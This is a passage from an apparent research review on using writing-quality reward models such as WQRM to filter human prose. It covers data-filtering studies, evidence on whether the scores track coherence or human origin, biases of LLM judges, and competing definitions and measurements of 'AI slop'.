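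Even so, the researchers doubt that the classifier's score measures general quality. They propose a test: a model trained on cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text at least as well as a model trained on that dirtier text. This mostly held when collections differed in their proportion of scrambled documents, but not when they differed in classifier score. The researchers conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

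They recommend using filters mainly to remove bad text at scale rather than to pick out a small, top-scoring subset. That advice suits how filters work, but their results don't support lenient thresholds. Accuracy mostly rose as the filters became stricter, and keeping 1% produced the better model in the two-stage experiment. However, 1% of 32 trillion tokens is still 320 billion, while the top 1% of a magazine's archive might be a few dozen paragraphs, where the scorer's individual mistakes would matter a great deal.

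None of this shows where to set a threshold for prose, because answering science questions has little to do with style. But the point about ratios probably applies to WQRM too, so a paragraph may score well largely because it's unlike LAMP's machine drafts.

### Several minimum scores

A document with a serious fault can still get a high overall score if its other strengths make up for it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this by setting a separate minimum for each of several qualities in *CuraWeb*, a collection of English text taken from 12 years of web pages. After removing exact duplicates, blocked sites and pages that broke basic rules, they had 34.2 billion documents. A small model trained on GPT-4o's ratings then scored each document on nine qualities. The filter removed any document that fell below the minimum on even one of four qualities (writing, coherence, completeness and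 safety), which left 23.2 billion documents, or 68%.

Suppose an essay scores 5, 5, 1 and 5 out of 5, with the 1 for completeness because the page breaks off halfway. Its average is 4, but it fails the completeness minimum. A similar minimum would be useful alongside WQRM for paragraphs cut from books, because WQRM doesn't separately measure whether a passage makes sense by itself.

The disadvantage is that the losses add up. If four minimums each rejected 10% of documents independently, they would reject 34% in total. In practice, the total is smaller because the same poor documents tend to fail several minimums.

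The filter also lowered the average value of the documents' content, which Li and colleagues measured by qualities such as knowledge, educational value and practical help. The average fell from 0.380 to 0.313, and the average for knowledge alone fell from 0.675 to 0.400. The paper's account of overall quality rising from stage to stage begins after this drop. Many of the discarded documents seem to have been informative but badly written or formatted. A later filter for content, followed by sampling that favored the best documents, raised the average to 0.521. Filtering letters or memoirs only for their prose could likewise discard the most interesting ones.

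In a test of the filter, models trained on text from the full process did about as well as models trained on text filtered only by rules, and the full process kept about twice as much text. The extra text is a clear gain for a developer who needs a lot of varied text. The rules in this comparison were presumably the traditional ones, which would have kept only 12.7 billion documents.

The traditional rules were strict because their limits suited ordinary web pages. For example, they required a minimum proportion of alphabetic text, which excluded pages full of equations. The team lowered that minimum from 0.8 to 0.26 and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules.

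The score-based filter also removed some topics more than others. It removed pages from online communities, games and reference sites at well above the average rate, but hardly any pages about religion or clothing. According to Li and colleagues, it removed pages mainly because of garbled text, broken sentences and other noise, not factual errors or unwelcome opinions.

Still, people in online communities often write in fragments on purpose, so a rule about sentences can exclude particular groups of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, a 2022 study, examined which social groups a filter favors. The same question applies to WQRM, because a small group of MFA-trained writers set its standard. A memoir written in dialect or in the author's second language could score low because of features that many readers would enjoy. Pham and colleagues don't report pass rates by genre, period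 or author.

### Checking what a filter kept

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write in Chinese. The team needed good human examples in genres ranging from fiction to contracts, so they collected texts from literary and writing-guide websites and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade each one from 1 to 5. Each genre had its own rubric, so contracts weren't judged by the standards for short stories. Most texts scored between 3 and 5, and the team discarded everything below 4. Experts then looked at the texts that remained.

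For each of the 1,302 items in the test, experts then compared the human text with versions by GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two experts judged each set and agreed 96.7% of the time, and a third expert settled the rest. They preferred one of the machine versions in 137 cases (10.5%), and the team used that version as the example instead of the human text.

The experts rated about nine in ten of the human texts above all three machine versions. That is good evidence about the texts the filter kept, but it doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the experts never judged the discarded texts. The filter made very little difference if 85% of those would also have beaten the machine versions, but it worked well if only 40% would have.

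## Does the score measure quality or human origin?

Pham and colleagues used WQRM to select paragraphs from books, but they refused to use it to judge the stories they built from those paragraphs. They suspected that it rewards the "humanness" of a text more than its coherence or grammar. If they're right, the score is of little use for choosing among human-written texts.

### The case for human origin

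In every LAMP pair, the better text is the one that a person edited. A model could therefore learn to detect signs of human writing and ignore everything else about the prose. This would explain why WQRM-R, the purely scalar version, chose the human paragraph in all 560 pairs of Synthetic Mirror, the part of the WQ benchmark that compares *New Yorker* paragraphs with machine versions.

That record looks too good for a measure of quality. When expert readers compared MFA writers' excerpts with excerpts from prompted language models, they chose the models' about 27% of the time. Published *New Yorker* prose is probably harder to beat, but it is unlikely to be better every time.

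The evidence that worried Pham and colleagues came from a simple experiment. They joined random fragments of human writing without any connecting phrases and had WQRM score the result. Here is an invented example of such a text:

> The bishop had never cared for oysters. By noon the second engine was on fire. She kept his letters in a biscuit tin, under the good tablecloths.

The joined fragments make no sense together, although each sentence is fine on its own. They averaged 8.494, higher than both ordinary machine stories and the team's "Frankentexts", stories that a language model assembles mostly from copied human passages and then edits for coherence.

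The Frankentexts in turn outscored the ordinary machine stories. But when annotators compared the two kinds of story, both produced by the language model Gemini, they found the Frankentext more coherent only 4% of the time. So the scores rose with the share of human text even where coherence fell, as the humanness hypothesis predicts.

### Where the fragments came from

Pham and colleagues had already used WQRM-R to discard paragraphs that scored below 7.5, and they don't specify whether the random fragments in this experiment came from the filtered collection. If the fragments did, a high score is hardly surprising, because WQRM was scoring text that it had helped to select.

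The filter could account for most of the 8.494, provided that joining the fragments doesn't change their scores much. As a rough calculation, suppose that paragraph scores follow a bell curve with an average of 6.5 before filtering. The paragraphs above 7.5 would then average about 7.8 if the standard deviation is 0.7, and about 8.4 if it is 1.5.

The same doubt applies to the Frankentexts. About 75% of the words in Gemini's Frankentexts came from the human paragraphs it was given, and the filter had already removed low-scoring paragraphs. These texts would probably have scored higher than ordinary machine stories even if WQRM's scores did not depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the words.

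But the filter doesn't fully explain the score. A reader who liked each fragment would still rate the jumble low, and WQRM apparently didn't. Its score is about what you'd expect from a program that rates each passage separately and takes the average.

### Ignoring coherence and rewarding human origin

These are separate faults, and the fragments are better evidence of the first. LAMP's editors usually kept the events of a draft in the same order, so the two versions in a pair are about equally coherent. Training on these pairs therefore teaches a scorer little about detecting incoherence. It could give a jumble of human fragments a high score because they contain few clichés and little purple prose.

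The experiment doesn't show whether WQRM ignores coherence or favors human text. Pham and colleagues could have checked by also joining random fragments of machine text. If those had scored as well as the stories they came from, WQRM would be ignoring coherence. A much higher score for human fragments than for machine fragments of similar quality would be evidence that it favors human text.

*StoryAlign* has more direct evidence on coherence. Its test asks a scorer to pick the best of four stories, and the researchers sorted the items by the quality that most clearly set the best story apart:

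| Deciding quality | Items | WQRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 265 | 16.6% |
| Creativity | 292 | 27.1% |
| Characterization | 215 | 24.2% |
| Fluency | 225 | 31.1% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 136 | 19.9% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. WQRM did slightly better on fluency but clearly worse on coherence, where it got 16.6% of 265 items right. Guessing would almost never score that low. WQRM tended to pass over the story that stood out as coherent. The categories are approximate because the researchers sorted the items by comparing scores for each quality. The stories are also longer than the paragraphs WQRM was trained on.

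The same test counts against the humanness hypothesis. Some items compare one human story with three machine stories and treat the human one as the best. A program that recognised those human stories and guessed on the other items would have done well above chance overall, but WQRM didn't. It evidently doesn't give writing a higher score just because a human wrote it. It scores published literary prose above machine prose, but it doesn't do the same for Reddit stories.

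### What a scorer can do that a detector can't

If WQRM only recognised human text, it should do about as well as an AI-text detector on every kind of pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues included the detector Pangram in their benchmark, and it matched WQRM only on pairs of one human and one machine text. They conclude that a detector tracks quality only when the machine text in a pair is judged worse.

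The difference is largest on LAMP-test, which compares machine drafts with edited versions of them. WQRM-R agreed with the expert readers on 76.1% of the pairs, and Pangram agreed with them on 56.5%. Editors made about eight changes per paragraph, so most of the wording even in the human-edited versions came from a machine.

Could WQRM have reached 76.1% just by spotting the human edits? Each set in LAMP-test consists of a draft, a machine-edited version and a human-edited version, so two of its three possible pairs include human editing. (The paper puts the share at a third, which seems to be a mistake.) Suppose that a program always chooses the human-edited version and guesses on the remaining pair. If the human-edited version wins a share h of its comparisons, then

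accuracy = (2h + 0.5) / 3

For an accuracy of 76.1%, h, the human-edited version's win rate, would have to be 89%. Individual writers ranked that version first only 65% of the time, so in their rankings it can't have won more than about 83% of its comparisons. The benchmark uses majority verdicts, which may have raised the win rate, so the explanation can't be ruled out. But it requires a program that always detects a handful of human edits in a machine-written paragraph.

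Pangram's low accuracy is limited evidence that WQRM measures quality rather than human origin. A detector may give a draft and its edited version the same score, and the benchmark broke ties at random. Pangram may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect a few edits, while WQRM could still respond to subtler traces of human work.

The trial with nine writers avoids this difficulty. Language models wrote all the drafts and made all the edits, so there were no human edits for the score to detect. The writers still preferred the higher-scoring version 66% of the time. The score must have reflected something those writers valued, even if it was only the absence of typical machine phrasing.

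*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* provides a little more evidence of this kind. Texts with more faults marked tended to have lower WQRM scores, with a correlation of 0.48 for news and 0.19 for search answers. The news articles included both human and machine texts, so a preference for human writing may have strengthened that correlation. The search answers all came from language models, so such a preference can't explain their correlation, but that correlation is very weak.

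Pairs of human-written texts are the most relevant to a filter for human prose. Style Mimic pairs writing by award-winning authors with students' imitations of it. WQRM-R chose the award-winning author 59.3% of the time, and the combined version of WQRM did so 67.3%. Pangram scored 47.3%, no better than guessing. Human origin can't distinguish the two texts in these pairs, so WQRM must respond to something else. However, WQRM-R's lead over chance is barely larger than the margin of error.

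### Fifty published passages under close reading

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a scorer and a detector in much finer detail. Twenty-six professional writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages on the same subjects by two versions of OLMo, an open language model. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers judged whether selected phrases made sense alone, fitted the context and were original. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

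One low-scoring phrase, by GPT-5, described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is original but didn't fit the passage. A writer called "knowing that he wouldn't", a phrase from a human passage, creative because of its blunt honesty, though its words are ordinary.

Passages with higher WQRM scores had more creative phrases (odds ratio 1.30) and more phrases that fitted the context (odds ratio about 1.33). Pangram's scores had no clear relation to either. Saakyan and colleagues, who include one of WQRM's creators, conclude that such reward models can predict both good and bad aspects of writing.

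Human origin could explain the result for creativity, although this looks like good evidence that WQRM measures quality. Human phrases had 1.7 to 2 times the odds of being creative that OLMo's phrases had. If half the passages are human, a program that only separated human from machine text would get an odds ratio of about √1.84 = 1.36 for each standard deviation of its score. WQRM's ratio of 1.30 is probably also per standard deviation, so separating the *New Yorker* passages from the machine text would be enough to produce it.

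The result for Pangram is harder to explain. Pangram separated the human and machine passages perfectly, so its scores should have predicted creativity for the same reason. The most likely explanation is that the analysis for Pangram removed more of the difference between sources than the other analysis did. The comparison would be much more informative if it used only the 50 human passages, because a filter for human prose has to find the more creative passages among those.

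### A reward model that noticed the missing links

Pham and colleagues also tried a different kind of disjointed text. They took the exact passages that Gemini had copied into its Frankentexts and removed the linking words. They then applied three measures to these texts, to the complete Frankentexts and to ordinary Gemini stories:

| Text | Utility | Variety | LLM judge (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
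| Copied passages without links | 0.60 | 2.67 | 2.88 |
| Complete Frankentexts | 9.27 | 2.74 | 4.21 |
| Ordinary Gemini stories | 6.41 | 1.76 | 3.18 |

"Utility", a measure of usefulness based on a creative-writing reward model, was about 15 times lower for the disjointed texts than for the Frankentexts. Utility also depends on variety among the texts, but that hardly changed, so the reward model must have responded to the loss of the links or to its consequences.

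The utility score fell sharply on disjointed text, whereas WQRM gave such text 8.494. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different fragments and only utility depends on how well a text fulfils the writing prompt, which a set of disjointed passages doesn't do. WQRM scores a text without reference to any prompt. Still, the utility result shows that a model trained to reward writing can penalize this kind of damage.

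The LLM judge made less of a distinction, scoring the disjointed texts only 0.3 points below ordinary Gemini stories, which were readable. This may be partly because it was instructed to favor striking expression "even if rough, fragmented, or unusual" and to penalize polished prose.

### Scorers that prefer machine prose

Pham and colleagues suspect that Skywork, a general reward model, has the opposite bias and favors machine writing. It gave human stories written for the same prompts an average score of 0.91, and ordinary stories from every language model scored well above that.

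Yet Skywork chose the human paragraph in 90.3% of the pairs in Synthetic Mirror. The two studies may have used different versions of Skywork, but they also used different human texts. Those in Synthetic Mirror came from *The New Yorker*, while the prompts in Pham's study, and probably the stories too, came from Reddit. WQRM's results follow a similar pattern. Both models' scores seem to depend more on the kind of human writing than on the fact that a person wrote it.

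LLM judges in early 2025 often preferred machine prose to published fiction. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the human paragraph 7.5% of the time, o1 25.8% and DeepSeek-R1 31.5%. Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its figure to 39.5%, still below chance. But o3 chose the human paragraph 67.7% of the time.

GPT-4o had written half of the machine paragraphs, so a judge might have favored its own style. But *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that LLM judges preferred machine summaries, including those by smaller models, to human ones. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. It remained even though presentation order also affected the verdicts, with larger models leaning toward the last summary and smaller ones toward the first.

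*StoryAlign*, from May 2026, reports the same tendency for stories. Existing reward models and LLM judges were much less accurate when the best story was written by a human than when all four came from language models. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because language models ranked many of the all-machine sets before people checked the rankings, and other language models would probably agree with those rankings. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, so the bias may be weaker in models from late 2026.

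Labels can bias a judge toward human prose. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people and 13 AI models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions. The passages had true labels, false labels or none. Both groups favored text labelled as human. In a second study, with 14 models acting as both writers and judges, the bias was 25.8 percentage points. An LLM judge can therefore prefer machine prose when the source is hidden but rate the same prose lower when the source is shown. A filter that uses an LLM judge should remove authors' names and other signs of origin, though this won't remove the bias toward machine style.

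Training on human and machine stories can also create a new bias while correcting an old one. In early experiments, *StoryAlign* found that a model trained to choose human stories over machine ones learned the task quickly and then performed poorly. It attributes this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two. *StoryAlign* therefore had two language models continue the same story and showed only one of them the human author's continuation. The version written with that help counted as better. Since both versions came from a machine, the reward model couldn't choose correctly just by recognising human text.

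Only about 10,000 of the team's 100,000 training pairs were of this kind. In about 30,000 others, the better text was a human story and the worse one was a machine rewrite of it. The resulting model did better than its rivals on human stories, but some of that advantage could come from learning to favor human-written text.

### What this means for a filter

When humans wrote all the candidate texts, origin can't affect the ranking. WQRM's near-perfect accuracy on pairs of human and machine text is therefore irrelevant to a filter for human prose, and its 59.3% accuracy on human pairs is a much better guide to how well the filter would work.

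Human paragraphs do differ, though, in how closely they resemble the prose of 2024 language models, and WQRM may well rank them by that. If so, a Victorian novelist's paragraph would lose points for containing "a sense of dread", a phrase that only later became common in machine prose. An LLM judge that favors machine-like prose might keep that paragraph and reject a plainer one.

WQRM's weakness on coherence matters even more, because large text collections contain many broken paragraphs. A scanner may skip a page and join two unrelated passages, or software may run two magazine columns together. WQRM might still give the result a high score because the individual sentences are good. A project that needs intact paragraphs should check for these errors separately.

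An LLM judge is the obvious tool for that check, but its verdicts on coherence need testing too. In an early version of their paper, Pham and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and human annotators on whether stories were coherent. Agreement was no better than chance (kappa −0.049), but the annotators didn't agree with one another either (−0.008). The models in Saakyan's study also struggled to find phrases that didn't fit their context. With worked examples, GPT-5 scored 13.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Random selection scored 2.3, while GPT-5 scored 41.3 at finding original phrases. A missing page should be much easier to notice than an odd phrase, but these studies didn't test that.

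In a collection that mixes human and machine text, however, a preference for human prose would help to remove the machine text, but a detector can do that more openly. If someone ran the detector first and then used a quality scorer on what remained, it would at least be clear why each paragraph was rejected.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to shuffle the sentences within good human paragraphs and score the paragraphs again. Each sentence is still human-written and well made, so any fall in the score must come from the damage to the paragraph as a whole.

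A score that stayed level wouldn't prove that WQRM rewards human origin, because a scorer that judges only wording would give the same result. Some further comparisons would separate these possibilities:

| Comparison | Overall quality | Wording only | Human origin only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human paragraph, intact or shuffled | Intact scores higher | No difference | No difference |
| Well-worded or badly worded human paragraph | Well-worded scores higher | Well-worded scores higher | No difference |
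| Good machine paragraph or poor human one | Machine scores higher | Machine usually scores higher | Human scores higher |

Readers who don't know the source should first confirm which paragraphs are good. They should also read the shuffled ones, since a paragraph that lists impressions may be almost as good after shuffling. The paragraphs should be 150 to 400 words long, like those in LAMP, so that an unusual length doesn't affect the result.

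For the good machine paragraphs, researchers could use excerpts that GPT-4o wrote after Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained it on the works of individual authors. Expert readers tended to prefer these excerpts to the MFA writers' excerpts, and Pangram rarely flagged them as machine-written. If WQRM also scored them highly, its scores would reflect how the prose reads, regardless of whether a human wrote it.

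If the change in score varies by about one point from paragraph to paragraph, 100 paragraphs would be enough for the shuffling test to measure the average change to within about 0.2 points. An average fall of more than a point would be reassuring, because professional writers usually agreed with WQRM about gaps of that size. A fall of 0.2 would mean that a shuffled paragraph could easily pass a threshold of 7.5.

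Pham and colleagues' experiment would also be easy to repeat with fragments drawn before the filter was applied. If each fragment were also scored separately, comparing the average of those scores with the jumble's score would show how much jumbling lowered it.

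## What "AI slop" means and how much of it a quality score detects

Depending on who uses the term, "AI slop" can mean text that is poorly written, machine-generated, produced in bulk, made without care, or unwanted by its recipient. These properties often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others. WQRM scores only the writing, so how much slop it detects depends on which meaning people have in mind. It also depends on whether people agree about which texts are slop, and the best available study suggests that they mostly don't.

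### Dictionary definitions

The word "slop" is much older than chatbots. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces its meaning from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste and then to rubbish in general. According to Oxford University Press's *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024), people were using it for overly sentimental literature by the mid-nineteenth century.

Oxford's modern definition of slop covers AI-generated content that people share online "in an indiscriminate or intrusive way" and that others see as low quality, inauthentic or inaccurate. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". Cambridge's definition, added in June 2025 and quoted in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), covers online content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

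Cambridge's definition includes slop that people write without AI, because of the word "especially". Merriam-Webster's requires AI, but the word "usually" makes large quantities optional. Oxford's is the only one that depends on how people share the content, and the only one that plainly includes well-written text that is inaccurate or inauthentic.

### Definitions based on effort and burden

The software developer Simon Willison compared slop to spam in May 2024. According to HaystackID's *Law Professors Propose a Three-Part Test for What Counts as AI Slop*, he used the word only for AI-generated content that was "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it".

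Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, take a similar approach in a 2026 draft article. Solove (2026) quotes their definition in *What's AI Slop?*. They define slop as automated output that takes little effort to produce, and that "asymmetrically burdens recipients and tends to degrade cultural domains". The burden is asymmetrical when readers have to do work that the sender skipped. If someone generates a report in a minute and six colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what it means, the sender saves some time but the colleagues lose two hours in total.

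Silbey and Hartzog use "cultural domains" to mean fields such as research and creative work. They argue that slop degrades these fields by crowding out better work, devaluing human effort and introducing errors. All three parts of their definition are matters of degree, so a text can be more or less sloppy.

Writing quality isn't one of the three parts of the definition. As HaystackID points out, the definition excludes a clumsy first draft but includes a polished report that nobody will vouch for. Automatic earthquake alerts aren't slop either, because although they take no human effort and recipients have to assess them, they probably improve earth science.

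Another legal scholar, Sag, objects in *The unwritten and the unread* that slop is then bad by definition, which doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular use of AI is bad. Degradation is also cumulative, and the author of one paper may be unable to assess it. Sag adds that the value of effort depends on context. Effort is part of the point of a personal letter, because it shows that the writer cares. By contrast, the law professor John McGinnis, whom Sag discusses, argues that unaided labor in legal scholarship is only a means to better public understanding of the law.

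Sag's objection seems right about individual cases, but it doesn't make the definition useless. "Pollutant" also means something harmful, and people can't tell whether a substance is a pollutant without finding out what it does. For the same reason, no program could apply Silbey and Hartzog's definition just by reading a paragraph.

### Machine writing and human slop

Some writers put more weight on where the text came from. In a *New Yorker* essay from May 2026, which Solove quotes, the historian Jill Lepore describes a "Great A.I.-Slop Flood". Her evidence is an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that machines were writing around half of new English-language online articles by the fall of 2024, up from less than 2% before ChatGPT. The estimate doesn't show how many of the articles were bad. Lepore also mentions a blind test in which people rated machine-made advertisements above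 human ones.

*Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship* (Earp, 2026), a post that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with minimal prompting and editing, argues that people produce slop too. Its main example of AI slop is the student essay that is fluent but has no substance. According to the post, much human criticism of AI is slop in the same sense, because critics repeat lines such as "It's just autocomplete" without working through the reasoning behind them.

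This view has the advantage of applying one standard to everyone, but it leaves out scale. MINT's *AI Slop*, a literature review, points out that hack writers in the age of print still faced the costs of paper, typesetting and distribution, while an extra page of machine text costs almost nothing. Someone with a language model can send a different empty essay to every editor in the country, whereas a critic who repeats a cliché on a panel wastes a few minutes of the audience's time.

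### Three hard cases

Here are three invented examples. A stranger emails an editor a polished essay that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt. A press officer hurriedly writes a release about an "industry-leading solution" without checking whether it makes sense. Someone asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator and gets a short, correct answer.

| Meaning of "slop" | Machine essay | Press release | Radiator answer |
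|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | No | Yes | No |
| Machine origin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass production | Depends on how many the stranger sent | Depends on how many the office produces | No |
| Lack of effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unwanted | Yes | Probably | No |

Text can be machine-written with little human effort and still not be slop. Hardly anyone would call the radiator answer slop, for example. Similarly, Sag read 60 to 80 papers in a year for two academic meetings, and many seemed to show signs of AI drafting, but only one struck him as pure slop.

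The press release is slop according to Cambridge's definition and Earp's post, but not according to Oxford, Merriam-Webster, or Silbey and Hartzog, because a person wrote it.

The essay is the most disputed case. It fits Willison's description exactly, but it isn't slop under Merriam-Webster's definition because the writing is good. Under Oxford's, the answer may depend on whether the stranger pretended to have written it. For Silbey and Hartzog, it would depend on what such essays do to the magazine and others like it.

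A good writing-quality score would be low for the press release and high for the other two. Used as a slop filter, it would let through the essay and reject the press release, which most of these definitions don't count as slop.

Whether a text is unwanted also depends on whom you ask. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop, mostly about images and video, and found that some users distinguished good AI content from slop and defended it. They therefore call slop "audience-contested". One of their examples, an AI-generated cat video, had 186.5 million views. 404 Media's *AI Slop* reports that LinkedIn gave its users a "Seems Like AI Slop" button in July 2026. Each click records one person's impression, which may combine all five meanings.

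### What a paragraph can and can't show

A paragraph score captures the quality sense of "AI slop" better than the other senses, though not completely. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists "superficial competence" among the typical features of slop, along with low effort and suitability for mass production. It gives the example of work memos with good grammar but no substance. A scorer trained to detect clichés and clumsy sentences might rate such a memo quite highly.

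A paragraph also contains some evidence of machine origin, which AI-text detectors use. Origin and quality are related. HaystackID describes a study in which editors of *Organization Science* ran the detector Pangram on the abstracts of submitted papers. The journal rejected without review 69.6% of papers whose abstracts scored 70% or more, compared with 43.7% of those that scored 15% or less. But the editors sent about 30% of the papers with the most machine-like abstracts to reviewers, so origin is a poor substitute for quality.

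Readers usually can't tell from a single text that it was mass-produced. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, received dozens of versions of one story, in which three scientists save the Earth from environmental collapse. According to the magazine article that Solove quotes, he eventually had to close submissions for a while. Someone who read only one version might have thought it merely weak. To detect that it was slop, a program would have to compare submissions with one another.

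Effort and burden depend even more on facts outside the text. The software project curl used to pay people who reported security flaws. HaystackID recounts that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, and that the project's founder blamed a surge in AI-generated reports. At 15%, volunteers have to check about seven reports to find one real flaw, and at 5% they have to check 20. A false report can be well written, so volunteers can only tell that it is false by examining the code.

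Some evidence of slop is spread across several paragraphs, so a paragraph scorer such as WQRM can't use it. *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures slop in scientific papers partly by looking at how their sections refer to one another. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers, this measure alone caught 65% of the AI-generated ones, while the detector Binoculars caught 24%. The study's overall slop score also tended to be lower for human papers that reviewers had rated more highly, so it reflects quality as well as whether a paper was AI-generated.

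Another approach is to count stock phrases. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes the EQ-Bench Slop-Score, which gives 60% of its weight to words that language models overuse, 25% to "not X, but Y" contrasts, and 15% to overused three-word phrases. This score is easier to explain than a learned one because anyone can see which phrases raised it. But a writer can lower it by swapping a few words, and an empty paragraph with none of these patterns will get a low score. *SlopBench* (2026) calls countable patterns like these "surface slop" and does not measure truth, coherence or usefulness.

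### Definitions from 19 experts

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* is the most detailed attempt to measure slop in prose. The researchers first asked 19 people to define the term. Eleven worked in language technology, machine learning or engineering, and the others were writers, linguists and a philosopher. Eight of the 19 had not come across "slop" as a term for AI content before they were asked to define it.

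The researchers sorted the answers into seven codes under three themes. Nine experts mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. Only one mentioned needlessly complex words.

| Theme | Code | Typical fault | Agreement (AC₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words with little content | 0.55 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Doesn't address the question or topic | 0.24 |
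| Information quality | Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided, or lacks a needed point of view | 0.73 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulas | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Ideas that don't connect | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Tone | Wordy, unnatural or wrong for the occasion | 0.24 |

The last column shows how much three copy-editors later agreed on which texts had each fault, measured by Gwet's AC₁. Like kappa, AC₁ corrects for chance agreement, but its correction is smaller when a label is rare. The choice of measure greatly affects the results here, since the kappas for the same codes ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18. The 0.75 for factuality must therefore come largely from texts that the editors agreed had no factual error.

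All seven codes describe the text itself, so none can record whether anyone published it. Yet one expert wouldn't call a rough human draft slop, and reserved the word for the "brazen publishing" of content that wastes a reader's time. The researchers also took their starting definition from Oxford's explanation of why it shortlisted "slop" in 2024, rather than from the dictionary-style entry above it. This left out the entry's requirement that people share the content indiscriminately or intrusively.

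Their study therefore measures slop as poor quality. The copy-editors' guide defined slop as low-quality AI-generated text but added that human writing can be sloppy too, and that a text isn't sloppy just because a machine wrote it. This definition makes the study a fair test of WQRM because it excludes most of the meanings of "slop" that a quality score couldn't capture.

### What three copy-editors marked

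The researchers had five professional copy-editors try out the codes, then kept three editors, with 15 to 30 years of experience, for the main study. Each read 71 news articles, some by journalists and some by language models, and 41 short machine-written answers to search questions. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgments.

For each text, the editors first decided whether it was slop overall. They then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each one a code. One example in their guide is the sentence "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", which is grammatical but nobody would naturally write. In another, someone asks how to run a faster marathon and is told that running is good for the heart.

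The editors overlapped fairly well on which passages were faulty, with scores of 0.64, 0.67 and 0.80 for the three pairs. The score is the share of one editor's highlighted text that the other also highlighted, but it counts as 1.0 when neither highlighted anything, and most news paragraphs probably had no highlights. The three editors marked 3.7, 5.9 and 12.6 passages per article. The two who marked the fewest had the highest overlap, as you'd expect if text that neither highlighted was raising the score. The scores are evidence that the editors agreed, but probably weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

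On the overall label, the editors barely agreed at all. The kappas for the three pairs were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of the texts slop. Two editors who did this at random would agree on

0.36² + 0.64² = 54%

of the texts, and a kappa of 0.11 raises that to only about 59%. A kappa of −0.12 lowers it to about 48%.

The researchers suggest that kappa looks poor here because slop was uncommon, but that can't explain much, since 36% isn't very rare and AC₁ was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. Agreement was somewhat better for news alone, where the best pair's kappa was 0.29, though another pair's was −0.15. With only 45 shared articles, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.3.

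The editors could find the same faults and still disagree about the label, perhaps because they had different ideas of how many faults make a text slop, or of which faults matter. In the news articles, one editor's labels were related to density, relevance, factuality and bias. Another's were clearly related only to density, and no code reliably predicted the third's. The editors also chose the label before they went through the text looking for faults.

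### Which faults predict the label

In news articles, the faults that editors marked correlated closely (0.70) with their overall labels. The instructions may explain part of this correlation. They told editors to highlight passages if they had called a text slop, and mentioned elsewhere that editors could also highlight minor problems in other texts. Editors who had just said a text was not slop therefore had less reason to look for faults in it.

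Relevance, density and tone predicted the label best overall, but relevance and tone were also among the codes the editors agreed on least. For news alone, coherence and bias were also significant predictors. For the search answers, the best predictors were factuality and structure.

These results suggest that WQRM is likely to miss the factual errors that matter so much in answers, because its training data don't cover them. The researchers matched LAMP's categories of faults to their own codes so that they could train a model on both. They classed clichés, awkward phrasing and shifts of tense as problems of tone, poor sentence structure as a problem of coherence, redundant exposition as density and repetition, and lack of detail as a problem of relevance. Nothing in LAMP corresponded to factuality or bias, but WQRM's training data do cover most of the faults that matter in news.

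### Language models as slop judges

The researchers gave the editors' guide to three language models and asked them to label the texts. The models agreed with the editors about as often as chance would predict, with kappas of 0.01 for GPT-5, −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.03 for o3-mini. They also called far fewer texts slop than the editors did. GPT-5 applied the label to 8% of the texts, o3-mini to 7% and DeepSeek-V3 to 3%. The editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, barely more than the roughly 34% expected from random labeling.

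This isn't good evidence that the models were worse judges than the editors, because the editors' kappas with one another were also close to zero. Another experienced copy-editor might have done no better. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026.

Asking GPT-5 to highlight the faulty passages was a fairer test, since the editors agreed more about those, but it still did badly. Only 14% of the text it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found 11% of what they had marked. Showing it up to five worked examples hardly helped. A much smaller model trained on the editors' highlights did better, but only about a third of the text it highlighted matched theirs.

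GPT-5's verdicts also depended heavily on the question. In a separate test that asked about one code at a time, it found low density in every article and irrelevance in 91%, compared with the editors' 32% and 27%. A model that rarely uses the word "slop" can still find faults almost everywhere when asked about a particular kind. An LLM judge's estimate of how much slop a collection contains is therefore likely to change with the prompt.

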